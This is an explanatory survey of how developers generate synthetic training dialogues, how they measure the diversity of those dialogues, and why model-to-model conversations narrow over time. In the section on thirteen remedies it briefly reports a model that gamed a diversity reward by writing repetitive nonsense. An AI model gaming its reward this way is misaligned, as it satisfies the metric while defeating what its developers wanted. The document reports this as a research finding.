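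A script, like the workflows of Ulmer and colleagues, lets its writer supply knowledge that a general model lacks, such as which question comes next and when to refuse. Scripts work poorly for replies that the writer didn't anticipate. Ulmer and colleagues found that when a client's answer was too unlike the sample answers, the agent usually improvised and never returned to the script.

### Turning reviews into requests

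A film service may have millions of reviews but no conversations about films. *An Empirical Study on Zero-Data Bootstrapping for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Surana, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such material can replace dialogues in building a conversational recommender, a system that suggests items in reply to what a user writes. The study used reviews, item descriptions and records of who liked what, but no conversations from the domain.

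Their program selects films from a collection of Amazon reviews. For each film, it gives GPT-4o three reviews and asks it to write a request that a user might make. In one example, the user has just seen a funny version of Hercules and wants other fresh takes on old stories. In a second call, the program gives GPT-4o only that request and asks for 20 recommendations. A smaller model then learns to produce the list from the request.

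These are single exchanges, so the smaller model isn't trained on examples of users rejecting a suggestion or changing their mind. The data also depends partly on human conversation, because the program gives GPT-4o five style examples from real film discussions on Reddit to make the requests sound natural.

Surana and colleagues tested the trained models on two existing sets of recommendation dialogues. The table shows results for the smaller set, INSPIRED, as the percentage of cases in which the right film ranked first and the percentage in which it ranked in the top 20. "Plain GPT-4o data" means examples that GPT-4o wrote without reviews.

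| Model | Training data | Right film first | Among first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 0.64 | 2.35 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Plain GPT-4o data | 0.76 | 3.29 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Data from reviews | 1.97 | 7.90 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 5.42 | 13.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | Plain GPT-4o data | 5.94 | 14.03 |
| Qwen3-4B | Data from reviews | 6.01 | 14.67 |

The reviews tripled how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model put the right film first. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the gain over plain GPT-4o data was within the margin of error. That model also did far better with no training than the smaller one did after all its training. A developer who could use either would gain more by switching to the larger model than by training the smaller one on synthetic data.

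About 92% of the film titles in the plain GPT-4o data matched a verified catalogue, compared with 77% in the data from reviews, yet the models learned less from the GPT-4o data. Surana and colleagues explain that checking titles against a catalogue favours popular films, which aren't necessarily the useful ones.

They also tested how to choose the films, since every film costs calls to GPT-4o. One method represents each film i as a vector xᵢ, taken from inside the model that will be trained, and repeatedly picks the film with the highest value of

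log(1 + xᵢᵀ Λ xᵢ), where Λ = (I + Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The sum runs over the films already chosen, and I is the identity matrix. The value is high when a film's vector points in a direction that the chosen films don't cover. On ReDial, the larger test set, choosing films by this value scored 7.5 for ranking the right film near the top, compared with 5.8 for random choice and 6.1 for choosing the most-reviewed films.

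Whether synthetic data could replace real dialogues depended on how many real ones there were. On INSPIRED, which has about 1,000 dialogues, a model trained only on synthetic data beat one trained on the real ones. On ReDial, which has about 10,000, a model trained on the real dialogues was competitive with one trained on synthetic data, and adding synthetic data to the real dialogues made the results slightly worse. All of these tests used dialogues about films, so results may differ in other fields.

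### Starting from a few human dialogues

Even a small number of real conversations can be enough to start generating synthetic ones. *Controllable Dialogue Simulation with In-Context Learning* (2022) took examples from a small set of human dialogues and put them in GPT-3's prompt to generate new ones. A second model, trained on the same small set, then revised the results. In most cases, adding these simulated dialogues to the original set helped more than adding the same number of extra human ones.

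Part of the reason may be that the simulated dialogues covered more. The program generated the users' goals, and the resulting conversations had more turns and included questions about more subjects than the human ones. Still, GPT-3 produced more varied dialogues with more accurate labels when it had more human examples to draw on.

Gao and colleagues used human dialogues in another way to build OlaMind, ByteDance's customer-service model. They call their first stage a "cold start", meaning the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, though they had plenty of human dialogues. They took conversations handled by the company's best human agents and had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, write the reasoning behind each reply. They then trained one model to produce similar reasoning for new cases, had other models write replies based on it, and used the best results as training data.

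This stage raised the model's benchmark score from 67.0 to 71.1. Copying only the human agents' replies lowered it to 64.9, and using DeepSeek-R1's reasoning without the human conversations lowered it to 63.3. So the gain came from combining the human replies with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

The first stage cut the rate of risky statements from 31% to 11% but raised the rate of made-up or unsupported content from 24% to 44%. The latter fell to 20% only after later reinforcement learning that specifically penalized it. The benchmark scores also warrant some caution, because OlaMind was built on the same proprietary model that judged most of the service quality.

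Live tests are better evidence. In community support, users marked 11.8% more sessions as resolved with the model from the first training stage than with ByteDance's existing assistant, and 28.9% more with the fully trained model. In livestream support, the increases were 8.1% and 18.4%. The first stage produced about two-fifths of the total gain in both settings.

### AMIE and the missing diseases

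*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes AMIE, Google's research system for diagnostic conversations. The researchers had 98,919 transcripts of visits to American clinics, but these covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit. The transcripts were also full of interruptions, slang and unexplained references. The researchers used self-play to generate 11,686 more dialogues in each round of training, covering 5,230 conditions.

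For each condition, a program collected 60 passages from the web about typical patients, symptoms and treatment. AMIE turned them into short case descriptions and then played every part in the consultation. The patient's prompt contained the case description, while the doctor's prompt said that the doctor knew nothing about the patient and should ask no more than two questions at a time. A third copy, the moderator, decided when the conversation was over. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the article, includes the prompts.

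A fourth copy, given the correct diagnosis, acted as critic and gave the doctor feedback on its manner and questions. The doctor then started over with the same patient, twice in all, with access to its earlier attempts. This probably produced better consultations, but it could also have let the doctor reach the diagnosis sooner than the new conversation justified. Knowing the diagnosis also made it easier for the researchers to filter the dialogues, because they could drop those in which AMIE got it wrong.

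AMIE was trained on real consultations before it simulated any. Its first round of fine-tuning used only existing data, including 89,027 of the real transcripts along with medical exam questions and answers written by experts.

In 159 text consultations with actors playing patients, specialists rated the final AMIE system above primary care physicians on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The physicians weren't used to consulting by live text chat, which probably held them back.

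The article doesn't show how much of this came from the simulated dialogues, because it reports no version of AMIE trained without them. The closest result is that the critic's feedback improved the dialogues themselves, according to an automatic rating. The 2024 version states that simulated dialogues improved AMIE's ability to generalise, but the 2025 article claims only that they let the researchers extend training quickly to many conditions.

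One test even suggests that AMIE's advantage in diagnosis came from interpreting what patients said better than the physicians did, rather than from getting more information out of them. Tu and colleagues had AMIE make diagnoses from the physicians' consultations as well as from its own, and its accuracy was about the same. AMIE could also have picked up this skill at interpretation from the exam questions or the original language model.

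*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) continues the work with simulated dialogues that follow a patient over several visits. It also adds reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, so any improvement could come from that training as well as from the simulated dialogues.

### What "zero data" means

"Zero data" usually means that only one kind of training data was missing. Surana and colleagues use the phrase to mean that they had no recommendation dialogues from the field, but they still used Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and GPT-4o.

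In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) use "zero data" in a much stricter sense. They start with two small models with random weights, so neither has learned anything from people. One model, the generator, writes short computer programs. A computer runs them, and the other model, the learner, trains to predict their output. The output is sequences such as 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, not conversation.

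The generator has to find programs that teach the learner something. Rewarding it for difficulty alone would fail, because random noise is as hard to predict as anything and teaches nothing. The reward for an output y is instead

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ δθ⟩|

Here ∇L(y) is the direction in which y would change the learner's weights, δθ is the difference between the learner's earlier and current weights, and P rescales each weight as the training algorithm does. The reward is high when an output would move the weights further in the direction they have already been moving. It is low for noise, because noise moves the weights in no consistent direction, and for patterns the learner has already mastered, because they hardly change the weights.

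As training went on, the learner improved at predicting English text, images, speech and music that it had never trained on. Given enough examples in its prompt, it could also reverse a string almost every time. The researchers used some web text and DNA sequences to choose settings such as the learning rate, but not for training. Training on the output of a hand-designed grammar, which resembles language more closely, worked better for text and code.

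The models in this experiment had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the experiment didn't test whether they could hold a conversation. Cowsik and colleagues don't propose their method as a replacement for natural data. They distinguish patterns that recur everywhere, such as copying and nesting, from facts about a particular world, which a model can learn only through contact with that world. Such facts include an airline's fee for changing a ticket and the way its customers ask about it.

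## Making thousands of dialogues differ, and measuring whether they do

If a developer runs one good pair of prompts 10,000 times, many of the transcripts will be nearly the same. In an airline dialogue, for example, the customer will keep asking, in slightly different words, to move one ticket by a day or two. Random sampling doesn't prevent this when the model gives most of the probability to a few continuations.

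### How much models repeat themselves and each other

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from WildChat, such as writing a motto for a social media page. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compared the answers by cosine similarity. A score of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have almost nothing in common.

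When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. So a developer who generates dialogues with several models probably gets less variety than the number of models suggests.

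*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found the same repetition in newer models but questioned how to read the similarity score. When the researchers had 15 of these models write metaphors, the average similarity within each model was 0.805. They then picked out pairs of responses from the original study that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas, compared with the 61% the original study reported for all same-request pairs. The convergence is real, but part of the score reflects only that both texts answer the same request. Rebooking dialogues share a task and a vocabulary, so they would score high even if the customers had quite different problems.

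Counting ideas avoids this problem, and the answers still look concentrated on a few of them. The newer models compared time to a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve subjects tested, and people may make the same comparison just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

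Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) do compare models with people in *Argument Collapse*, though on essays rather than dialogues. They took 1,039 essays that people wrote for 195 New York Times debates and had five current models answer the same questions. About 65% of the people's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. The newspaper invited its writers and probably chose people who disagreed, so ordinary users may differ less.

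### Typicality bias and other causes

Much of the repetition arises after pretraining. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it to the people who rate answers for preference tuning. They argue that raters favour text that feels familiar even when it is no better than the alternative, and they call this typicality bias. In their model, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

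r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref is the probability that the base model (the model before post-training) gives it, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. Training raises the reward, while a penalty with weight β keeps the model close to the base model. Among answers that are equally good, the result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

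Any bias above zero makes γ greater than 1, which makes likely answers even more likely. Suppose the base model opens a customer's message in three equally good ways, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If γ is 2, these become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If γ is 5, they become 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, and the third opening almost disappears from the data.

To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. Some of this estimated bias may be good judgement, because a typical answer can be clearer than an equally correct alternative.

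Preference data can't be the only cause, because diversity falls before preference tuning begins. When Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of the open model Tulu 3 write poems, the diversity score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares versions of Olmo 3 across 15 tasks. One version, trained on reasoning written by only two other models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and 4% in preference tuning. Another, fine-tuned on data from a wider range of sources, lost 38% and 23% in the same two stages. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. The comparison isn't clean, because the versions differed in more than the number of teachers. But the results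 suggest a risk for self-play data, which often comes from one or two models.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, is to ask the model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of just one joke. A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, but when asked for several with probabilities, it gives a typical spread of jokes, which can be close to what the base model learned. On poems, stories and jokes, the method's answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. With Tulu 3, it kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

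Much of this gain may come from asking for several answers at once, with or without probabilities. People rated the variety of pairs of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For poems, the probabilities made more difference, with scores of 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers at once, or slightly worse. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o reached 90% coverage within 50 answers when asked plainly and 84% with Verbalized Sampling.

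Rewording the prompt also helps, though the benefit is less clear. It seems to shift some answers away from the most common idea without reliably producing new ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers spread over about three times as many directions in the embedding space. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

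Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't repair the loss of diversity at the time of generation alone, because switching off the model's reasoning step didn't bring the diversity back. They didn't test requests for several answers, so Zhang and colleagues' results contradict their broader conclusion but not their experiment.

Verbalized Sampling can also be used at each turn of a dialogue. In one test, a model played a person whom GPT-4.1 tried to persuade to give to charity. At each turn, the model listed several possible replies with probabilities, and the program picked one. The simulated donations matched those in 200 real conversations more closely than donations simulated with direct prompting. The drawback is that the model generates several user messages for every one the program keeps.

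### What the measures count

The table shows four common ways to measure the diversity of a set of dialogues.

| Measure | What it computes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | Number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number | Sameness of meaning; also falls as the text gets longer |
| Self-BLEU | Average overlap in word sequences between each dialogue and all the others (lower means more diverse) | Sameness of meaning, since a paraphrase counts as different |
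| Average embedding distance | One minus the average cosine similarity of all pairs | Growth in the number of kinds once most pairs are far apart |
| Vendi score | The effective number of different dialogues | Any difference that the chosen similarity function ignores |

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea of an effective number from ecology, where it describes how many species a population contains once their relative sizes are taken into account. The calculation starts from a table K that holds the similarity of every pair among n dialogues, with 1 for identical and 0 for wholly different. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

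VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The eigenvalues add up to 1. If the set consists of groups of identical dialogues, and different groups have nothing in common, each nonzero eigenvalue is one group's share of the set.

A set of four dialogues might consist of two pairs, with the dialogues identical within each pair and wholly different between pairs. Each pair makes up half the set, so the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. The entropy, which is the sum in the formula with its minus sign, is log 2, and the score is 2. If all four dialogues are wholly different, the eigenvalues are ¼ each, the entropy is log 4 and the score is 4. In practice, the dialogues in a pair are rarely identical. If the similarity within each pair is 0.8, the score is about 2.8.

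Average distance can change little even when a dataset gains many new kinds of dialogue. Suppose 1,000 dialogues form ten groups of 100 identical dialogues. The average distance between dialogues is 0.90 and the Vendi score is 10. If the same 1,000 dialogues instead form 100 equal groups, the distance rises only to 0.99, while the Vendi score rises to 100. A developer who looked only at the distance might conclude that the extra 90 kinds of dialogue had added almost no variety.

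Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, split diversity into variety, balance and disparity. For the airline, variety would be the number of kinds of request, balance would be how evenly the dialogues are spread over them, and disparity would be how different the kinds are from each other. They built sets of 10,000 items, changing only one of the three parts at a time, and checked whether 21 measures moved in the right direction. Average distance, the most common measure, did worse than several others on all three parts. Graph entropy, which is computed from a network linking the embeddings, did best overall. Their natural texts differed by Wikipedia topic, so the ranking may not hold for differences in how customers behave.

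A diversity measure can't correct for an unsuitable similarity function. A function that compares words or subjects would rate "I have my booking reference" and "I've lost my booking reference" as similar, though they should lead to different conversations. A developer could instead label what happens in each dialogue, such as whether the customer has the reference or changes their mind after paying, and base the similarity on those labels.

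### Length and wording

Diversity measures that count words depend on the amount of text. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains that the longer a text becomes, the less likely the next word is to be new. The share of different words therefore falls with length, and so does distinct-n. A set of long dialogues can score lower than a set of short ones, and 10,000 dialogues can score lower than 1,000 of the same kind. A fair comparison needs equal amounts of text or a correction for length.

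Even a corrected score can mislead, because a model can word the same thought in many ways. "Please move my Friday flight to Sunday" and "Could you rebook me two days later?" have almost no words in common. Karouzos and colleagues used a version of distinct-n that divides the number of different word sequences by the number expected by chance. In story writing, this score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the fully trained reasoning model, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the wording became more varied as the stories became more alike. Averaged over all the tasks, the Vendi score for 16 answers to the same prompt fell from about 3.4 before post-training to 1.8 after it.

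*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting how far a text can be compressed, how often long word sequences recur, and Self-BLEU, because these scores have little correlation with one another. They are useful for finding stock phrases, but all three measure wording, so a dataset could score well and still contain the same conversation thousands of times in different words.

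### Seeds that make dialogues differ

Developers get most of their variety by giving each dialogue a different seed. The simplest method is a topic tree, like the one behind UltraChat, in which a model lists broad topics and then divides them into subtopics. *DiaSynth* (Suresh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds personas to the tree. A model splits each of 16 topics into six subtopics and writes six personas for each subtopic, while a similarity check removes topics and personas that are too close to others. Two personas then discuss the subtopic, and the prompt also has the model work out the setting, the mood and how formal the speakers are. Six personas make 15 possible pairs, so the 96 subtopics allow up to 1,440 dialogues. The generated datasets contained between 1,035 and 1,410.

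Personas can also come from a ready-made collection. The largest is Persona Hub, from 2024, with about a billion short descriptions of people. Suresh and colleagues argue that combining random personas with random topics leads to superficial talk, so they have the model write personas to suit the subtopic. That makes the conversations more coherent but rules out unlikely combinations, including some that occur in real life. With either method, a persona may not make a simulated user behave like a real person.

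*ConvoGen* (Gody, Goudy and Tawfik, 2025) uses GPT-4o to generate a small group of people, their relationships and a situation that brings them together, followed by a topic and an opening line. A separate agent then plays each person. To keep GPT-4o from reusing one pattern, the program replaces the example in its prompt with situations generated earlier. The gain is small. With the same personas, the average vocabulary score rose from 80 to 84, but in another setup it fell by one point.

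Real first messages bring in requests that a developer might not think of. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 100 WildChat requests by hand into 17 subcategories. GPT-4o then labelled all 26,070 open-ended requests and found 314 more categories. *TurnWise* and *DialogueForge* both use real messages for this reason. An airline with no assistant could borrow messages from a general chatbot, but they wouldn't show what its own passengers ask.

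### More vocabulary without more coverage

Gody and colleagues found that their synthetic conversations had a more varied vocabulary than human ones. They measured this with MTLD, the average number of consecutive words over which the share of different words stays above 72%. Their datasets scored between 80 and 129, compared with 50 to 63 for three collections of casual human conversation.

The score doesn't show that the dataset covers more of what people talk about, because it is calculated within each conversation and then averaged. A dataset of 500 copies of one conversation would score as high as the original. The human collections also consist of small talk in turns of about 12 to 14 words, while the generated turns averaged 20 to 96 words. The highest scores came from the wordiest agents, and Gody and colleagues compare them to academic writing. People chatting casually use simpler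 language, so a high score may even mean the conversations are less realistic.

Kim and colleagues show that a set of essays can be diverse and still omit many of the arguments people make. When they asked models to make their essays as different as possible, between 45% and 82% of each model's main arguments were unique, and one model exceeded the human figure of 65%. Yet each model covered only about half of the arguments that people had made. Pooling five models raised this to 74%, but the pool recovered only 68% of the arguments that a single person had made, compared with 98% of the common ones.

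Between 40% and 52% of each model's arguments matched nothing the human writers had said. Some of these may be good arguments, since each debate had only about five human writers. But they would all raise a diversity score, whether or not a person would make them.

### How much diversity helps the trained model

More varied data can train a better model. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write sets of 1,000 mathematics problems using different kinds of request. Qwen3-32B solved the problems, and the researchers fine-tuned three small models on each set. The table gives the average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

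| How the problems were requested | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training on synthetic problems | 32.8 |
| One at a time | 30.6 |
| Five at a time | 34.3 |
| Five at a time, with probabilities | 36.1 |
| Five at a time, with probabilities, over several turns | 37.5 |

Training on problems requested one at a time made the models worse on average. The way of requesting may also have changed how hard or well constructed the problems were, so diversity may not fully explain the result.

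Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, varied diversity more directly. In a question-answering task, they replaced some generated questions with paraphrases of others, and in a story task, they changed the number of topics. They created seven levels of diversity for each task, with about 30,000 examples per level. They trained models of 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and measured the loss on real examples.

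In the main experiment, more diverse synthetic data gave a lower loss in both tasks, but no synthetic dataset did as well as the real one, even when the generated stories were more diverse than the real stories. The generated stories also differed from the real ones in length and other respects, and the difference tended to grow with diversity. A measure of the distance between the two distributions rose from 2.5 at the lowest level of diversity to 3.0 at the highest.

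The effect of diversity also depended on model size. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the question-answering test with different amounts of data, the smallest model got worse as diversity increased, while the 1-billion-parameter model improved at first and then declined. The researchers think small models struggle to fit varied examples about long documents.

Synthetic data helped most when real data was scarce and the two were alike. Adding generated examples to 2,204 real question-answering examples improved the results, and less varied additions helped more. However, the 1-billion-parameter model got worse with 80% generated data. For stories, where the generated data was further from the real data, performance declined as the researchers added more. When they replaced real examples with generated ones and kept the dataset the same size, even a 10% share raised the loss in both tasks.

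These experiments don't show how diverse dialogue data should be, because they measured diversity by wording, using distinct-5, and neither task was a conversation. The test also favoured data that resembled one collection, so a good story of an unusual length would have counted against the training data. But the results do suggest adding the kinds of variety found among real users. For an airline, these could include customers who have lost their reference or write in two languages. Giving every customer an exotic profession and an elaborate vocabulary would raise many of the same scores but make the data less like the airline's real passengers.

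## Why long conversations between models narrow

A conversation between models can lose variety as it goes on, even if it started from an unusual seed. The program sends each model the transcript so far, and the model tends to continue in the same manner. If the traveller in the airline example apologises twice for the trouble, a third apology becomes more likely, and the agent's reassurances make a fourth more likely still. This reinforcement comes from the growing transcript, since the models' weights don't change.

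A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a conversation has two themes, and s is the first theme's share of the turns so far. Let the chance that the next turn takes up the first theme be

p = sᵏ / (sᵏ + (1 − s)ᵏ)

With k = 1, the models return to each theme in proportion to how often it has come up, and the mixture settles wherever the first few turns happened to push it. With k above 1, the more common theme gets a larger share of new turns than it had of earlier ones. If k is 2, a theme with 60% of the turns has a 69% chance of getting the next one, and a theme with 80% has a 94% chance. Eventually one theme takes over. Real conversations are more complicated, but the same logic applies to phrases, tones and habits.

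### A thousand rounds without a topic

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this effect in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. They use "semantic collapse" to mean that the range of meanings narrows during an exchange even though the models' weights don't change. This differs from model collapse, which comes from repeatedly retraining models on model output.

The researchers put three copies of one model in a conversation and told them they existed in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules". The copies had no topic, task or reward. In each round they spoke in random order and could react to one another, producing about seven messages. Each copy received the latest messages and older ones that the program retrieved from a memory. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, completed three runs of 1,000 rounds each. Most of the other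 tests lasted 200 rounds.

The researchers turned the text of every ten rounds into one embedding, eₜ, and measured how far the conversation had moved from its first ten rounds:

Dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁)

Over the last 500 rounds, this distance averaged 0.192. As a check that the distance reflects meaning, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated the similarity of 200 pairs of ten-round stretches without seeing the distances. Their ratings fell as the distance rose, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.72.

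The vocabulary kept growing. In the last 200 rounds, the models still introduced about 0.7 new words per 100, twice the rate expected if words were drawn at random in proportion to how often each run used them. The distance from the start rose at first and then levelled off. A conversation can stay near its opening and remain as varied as before, so a small distance doesn't prove that it has narrowed. Two other measures test for narrowing more directly.

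One measure of diversity is the Vendi score, the effective number of different items in a set. Kong and colleagues cut the text into blocks of 16 tokens, drew ten blocks at random, computed the score and divided it by ten. The average over 200 draws fell from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last third. This is a tiny drop, from about 7.2 different blocks in ten to 7.0, but blocks of a dozen words may be too short to reveal a change of subject.

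The other measure is a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. By this measure, the effective number of topics in a ten-round stretch fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the conversations narrowed rather than merely stayed on the same topics.

### The comparison with Reddit

The researchers gave six questions from the forum AskReddit to four models, each running as a group of three copies. They compared 20,000 tokens of each conversation with 20,000 tokens of real comments on the same question. The average distance between the first 200-token passage and later ones was 0.507 in the human threads and 0.367 in the models' conversations. The Vendi score, again divided by the number of items, was 0.562 for people and 0.249 for the models. It rose slightly during the human threads and fell slightly during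 the models' conversations.

A Reddit thread isn't much like a conversation, though, because many people contribute and a lot of them answer the question without responding to earlier comments. Adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the difference only to 0.126, but that adjustment can't account for people writing independently of each other.

Much of the gap also seems to exist before any feedback can build up. In a second comparison, Kong and colleagues measured how far each message was from the first one in 2,000 Reddit threads and in the models' topic-free conversations. At the second message, the average distance was 0.690 on Reddit and 0.283 for the models. At the 92nd, it was 0.748 and 0.458, so the gap had shrunk from 0.41 to 0.29. A long transcript can't explain a gap that is already there at the second message. Part of the gap reflects message length, but models also agree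 with and echo each other from the start.

### Thirteen attempts to prevent it

One possible remedy is to add randomness by raising a model's temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the likeliest. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary 36-fold for Phi-4 and 21-fold for GPT-4-mini. But the distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.11 to 0.03 for GPT-4-mini, and separate runs became almost indistinguishable. The text at temperature 2 was largely gibberish, and different passages of gibberish have very similar embeddings. Within runs, moderate temperatures generally did best.

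Kong and colleagues tested 13 kinds of change, including temperature. The table shows how some of the others altered the average distance from the start of a run and the average distance between runs. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

| Change | Model | From the start | Between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to avoid earlier topics and formats | GPT-4-mini | +0.089 | −0.054 |
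| Brainstorming task with three assigned roles | GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.106* | −0.203* |
| Three different models in one conversation | Mixed | −0.011 | −0.086* |
| Weakened tendency to agree | Llama 3 8B | +0.022 | +0.010 |
| Penalty on words that resemble recent messages | Llama 3 8B | −0.034 | −0.106* |
| Unrelated text inserted every 30 rounds | GPT-4-mini | +0.052 | −0.017 |
| Reinforcement learning for diversity | Qwen-7B | +0.403* | +0.259* |

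Only reinforcement learning made a large difference. It rewarded messages whose embeddings were far from those of recent messages, the opening rounds and what the other copies had just written, and the model learned to earn that reward by writing nonsense. One run consisted largely of variations on "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with fragments of code. The runs scored as different from each other because each repeated different nonsense.

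The gain within a run also came mostly from a single early jump. When the researchers measured distance from the second ten rounds instead of the first, the gain shrank to 0.094 and was no longer significant. Their conclusion that nothing reliably raised diversity within a run depends on this figure.

The other results are weaker evidence because most conditions had only three runs per model. The instruction to avoid earlier topics raised the distance from the start by 0.02 to 0.09 for all four models that received it. GPT-4-mini's baseline was only about 0.12, so a real gain of 0.09 would be substantial, but three runs are too few to distinguish it from chance. The instruction also didn't make separate runs differ more from each other, and a developer building a dataset probably cares more about differences between runs.

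### One speaker is enough

Politeness doesn't seem to explain the narrowing. Kong and colleagues tested whether conversations narrow because each model agrees with the last speaker until nobody has anything to add. They altered Llama 3's internal activations to reduce its preference for answers that match a user's views. The preference fell by 58%, but the conversations stayed about as narrow. Two models with fewer safety restrictions showed the same pattern.

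When a single model wrote alone, with its own earlier text as context, the text's distance from its start again rose quickly and then more slowly. Using three speakers instead of one made no statistically significant difference to that distance for any of the four models tested. The cause may therefore be how a model continues its own text, whatever roles the prompts assign.

Copying is probably part of the cause. Some components of a language model, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. The researchers fed the transcripts back through Llama 3 8B and examined 759 cases in which the current token had usually been followed by the same continuation earlier in the conversation. In 61% of them, the model ranked that continuation first. The heads also attended to such continuations slightly more as the conversation went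 on.

A test with the file compressor gzip supports the idea that conversations narrow because the models reuse what has already been said in them. Gzip compresses text better when the text repeats earlier material. It compressed late stretches of a run better when given that run's own history than when given the history of another run by the same model, and this advantage was greater late in a run than early on. If the models had only drifted towards their favourite phrases, the other run's history should have helped about as much.

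### Two copies of Claude

The best-known case of narrowing comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report Anthropic released with the model in May 2025. Anthropic connected two copies of the model with prompts such as "You have complete freedom" and analysed 200 of the resulting conversations, each 30 turns long. In 90% to 100% of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then moved on to effusive gratitude, and most conversations ended with themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or silence.

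The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average. "Eternal" averaged 54 uses and "love" 53. In one transcript, a spiral emoji appeared 2,725 times. Anthropic calls this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reports that it emerged without training intended to produce it. Kyle Fish, who set up the experiments, recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all the conversations took the same path, though they varied in flavour and in where exactly they ended.

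Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that training may have given Claude a slight leaning towards spiritual talk, which is barely noticeable in one reply but accumulates as two copies build on each other's replies. This fits the feedback described above, but the post offers an interpretation and reports no experiment.

Later models converge on other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an unofficial summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a repeat of the test with 200 conversations for each of seven models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). The Opus 4 figure is probably lower than in 2025 because it counts only each conversation's main topic. The most common topic was the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%) and performativity for Opus 4.6 (46%).

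For Mythos Preview, the most common topic was uncertainty, at 50%. According to *Section 7* of the same summary, 55% of its conversations ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation itself, rather than in bliss or strings of emoji. Newer training therefore changed how the conversations ended and made the endings more readable, but half of the conversations still shared one theme.

*Open Character Training* includes similar conversations in its data, so a developer who uses its method should check whether the transcripts all drift the same way.

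### How much of this applies to training dialogues

Most self-play training dialogues are far shorter than the conversations in these experiments, and even CAMEL stopped at 40 messages. The main study's first measurement covers ten rounds, or about 70 messages, so a whole training dialogue would end before that first measurement was complete. The study's figure of 0.192 therefore doesn't measure anything that happens within a dialogue of that length.

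Training dialogues also usually have a task, and a conversation about rebooking a flight should stay on that subject. Developers should worry instead about repetition across the dataset, such as every customer growing more grateful in the same words.

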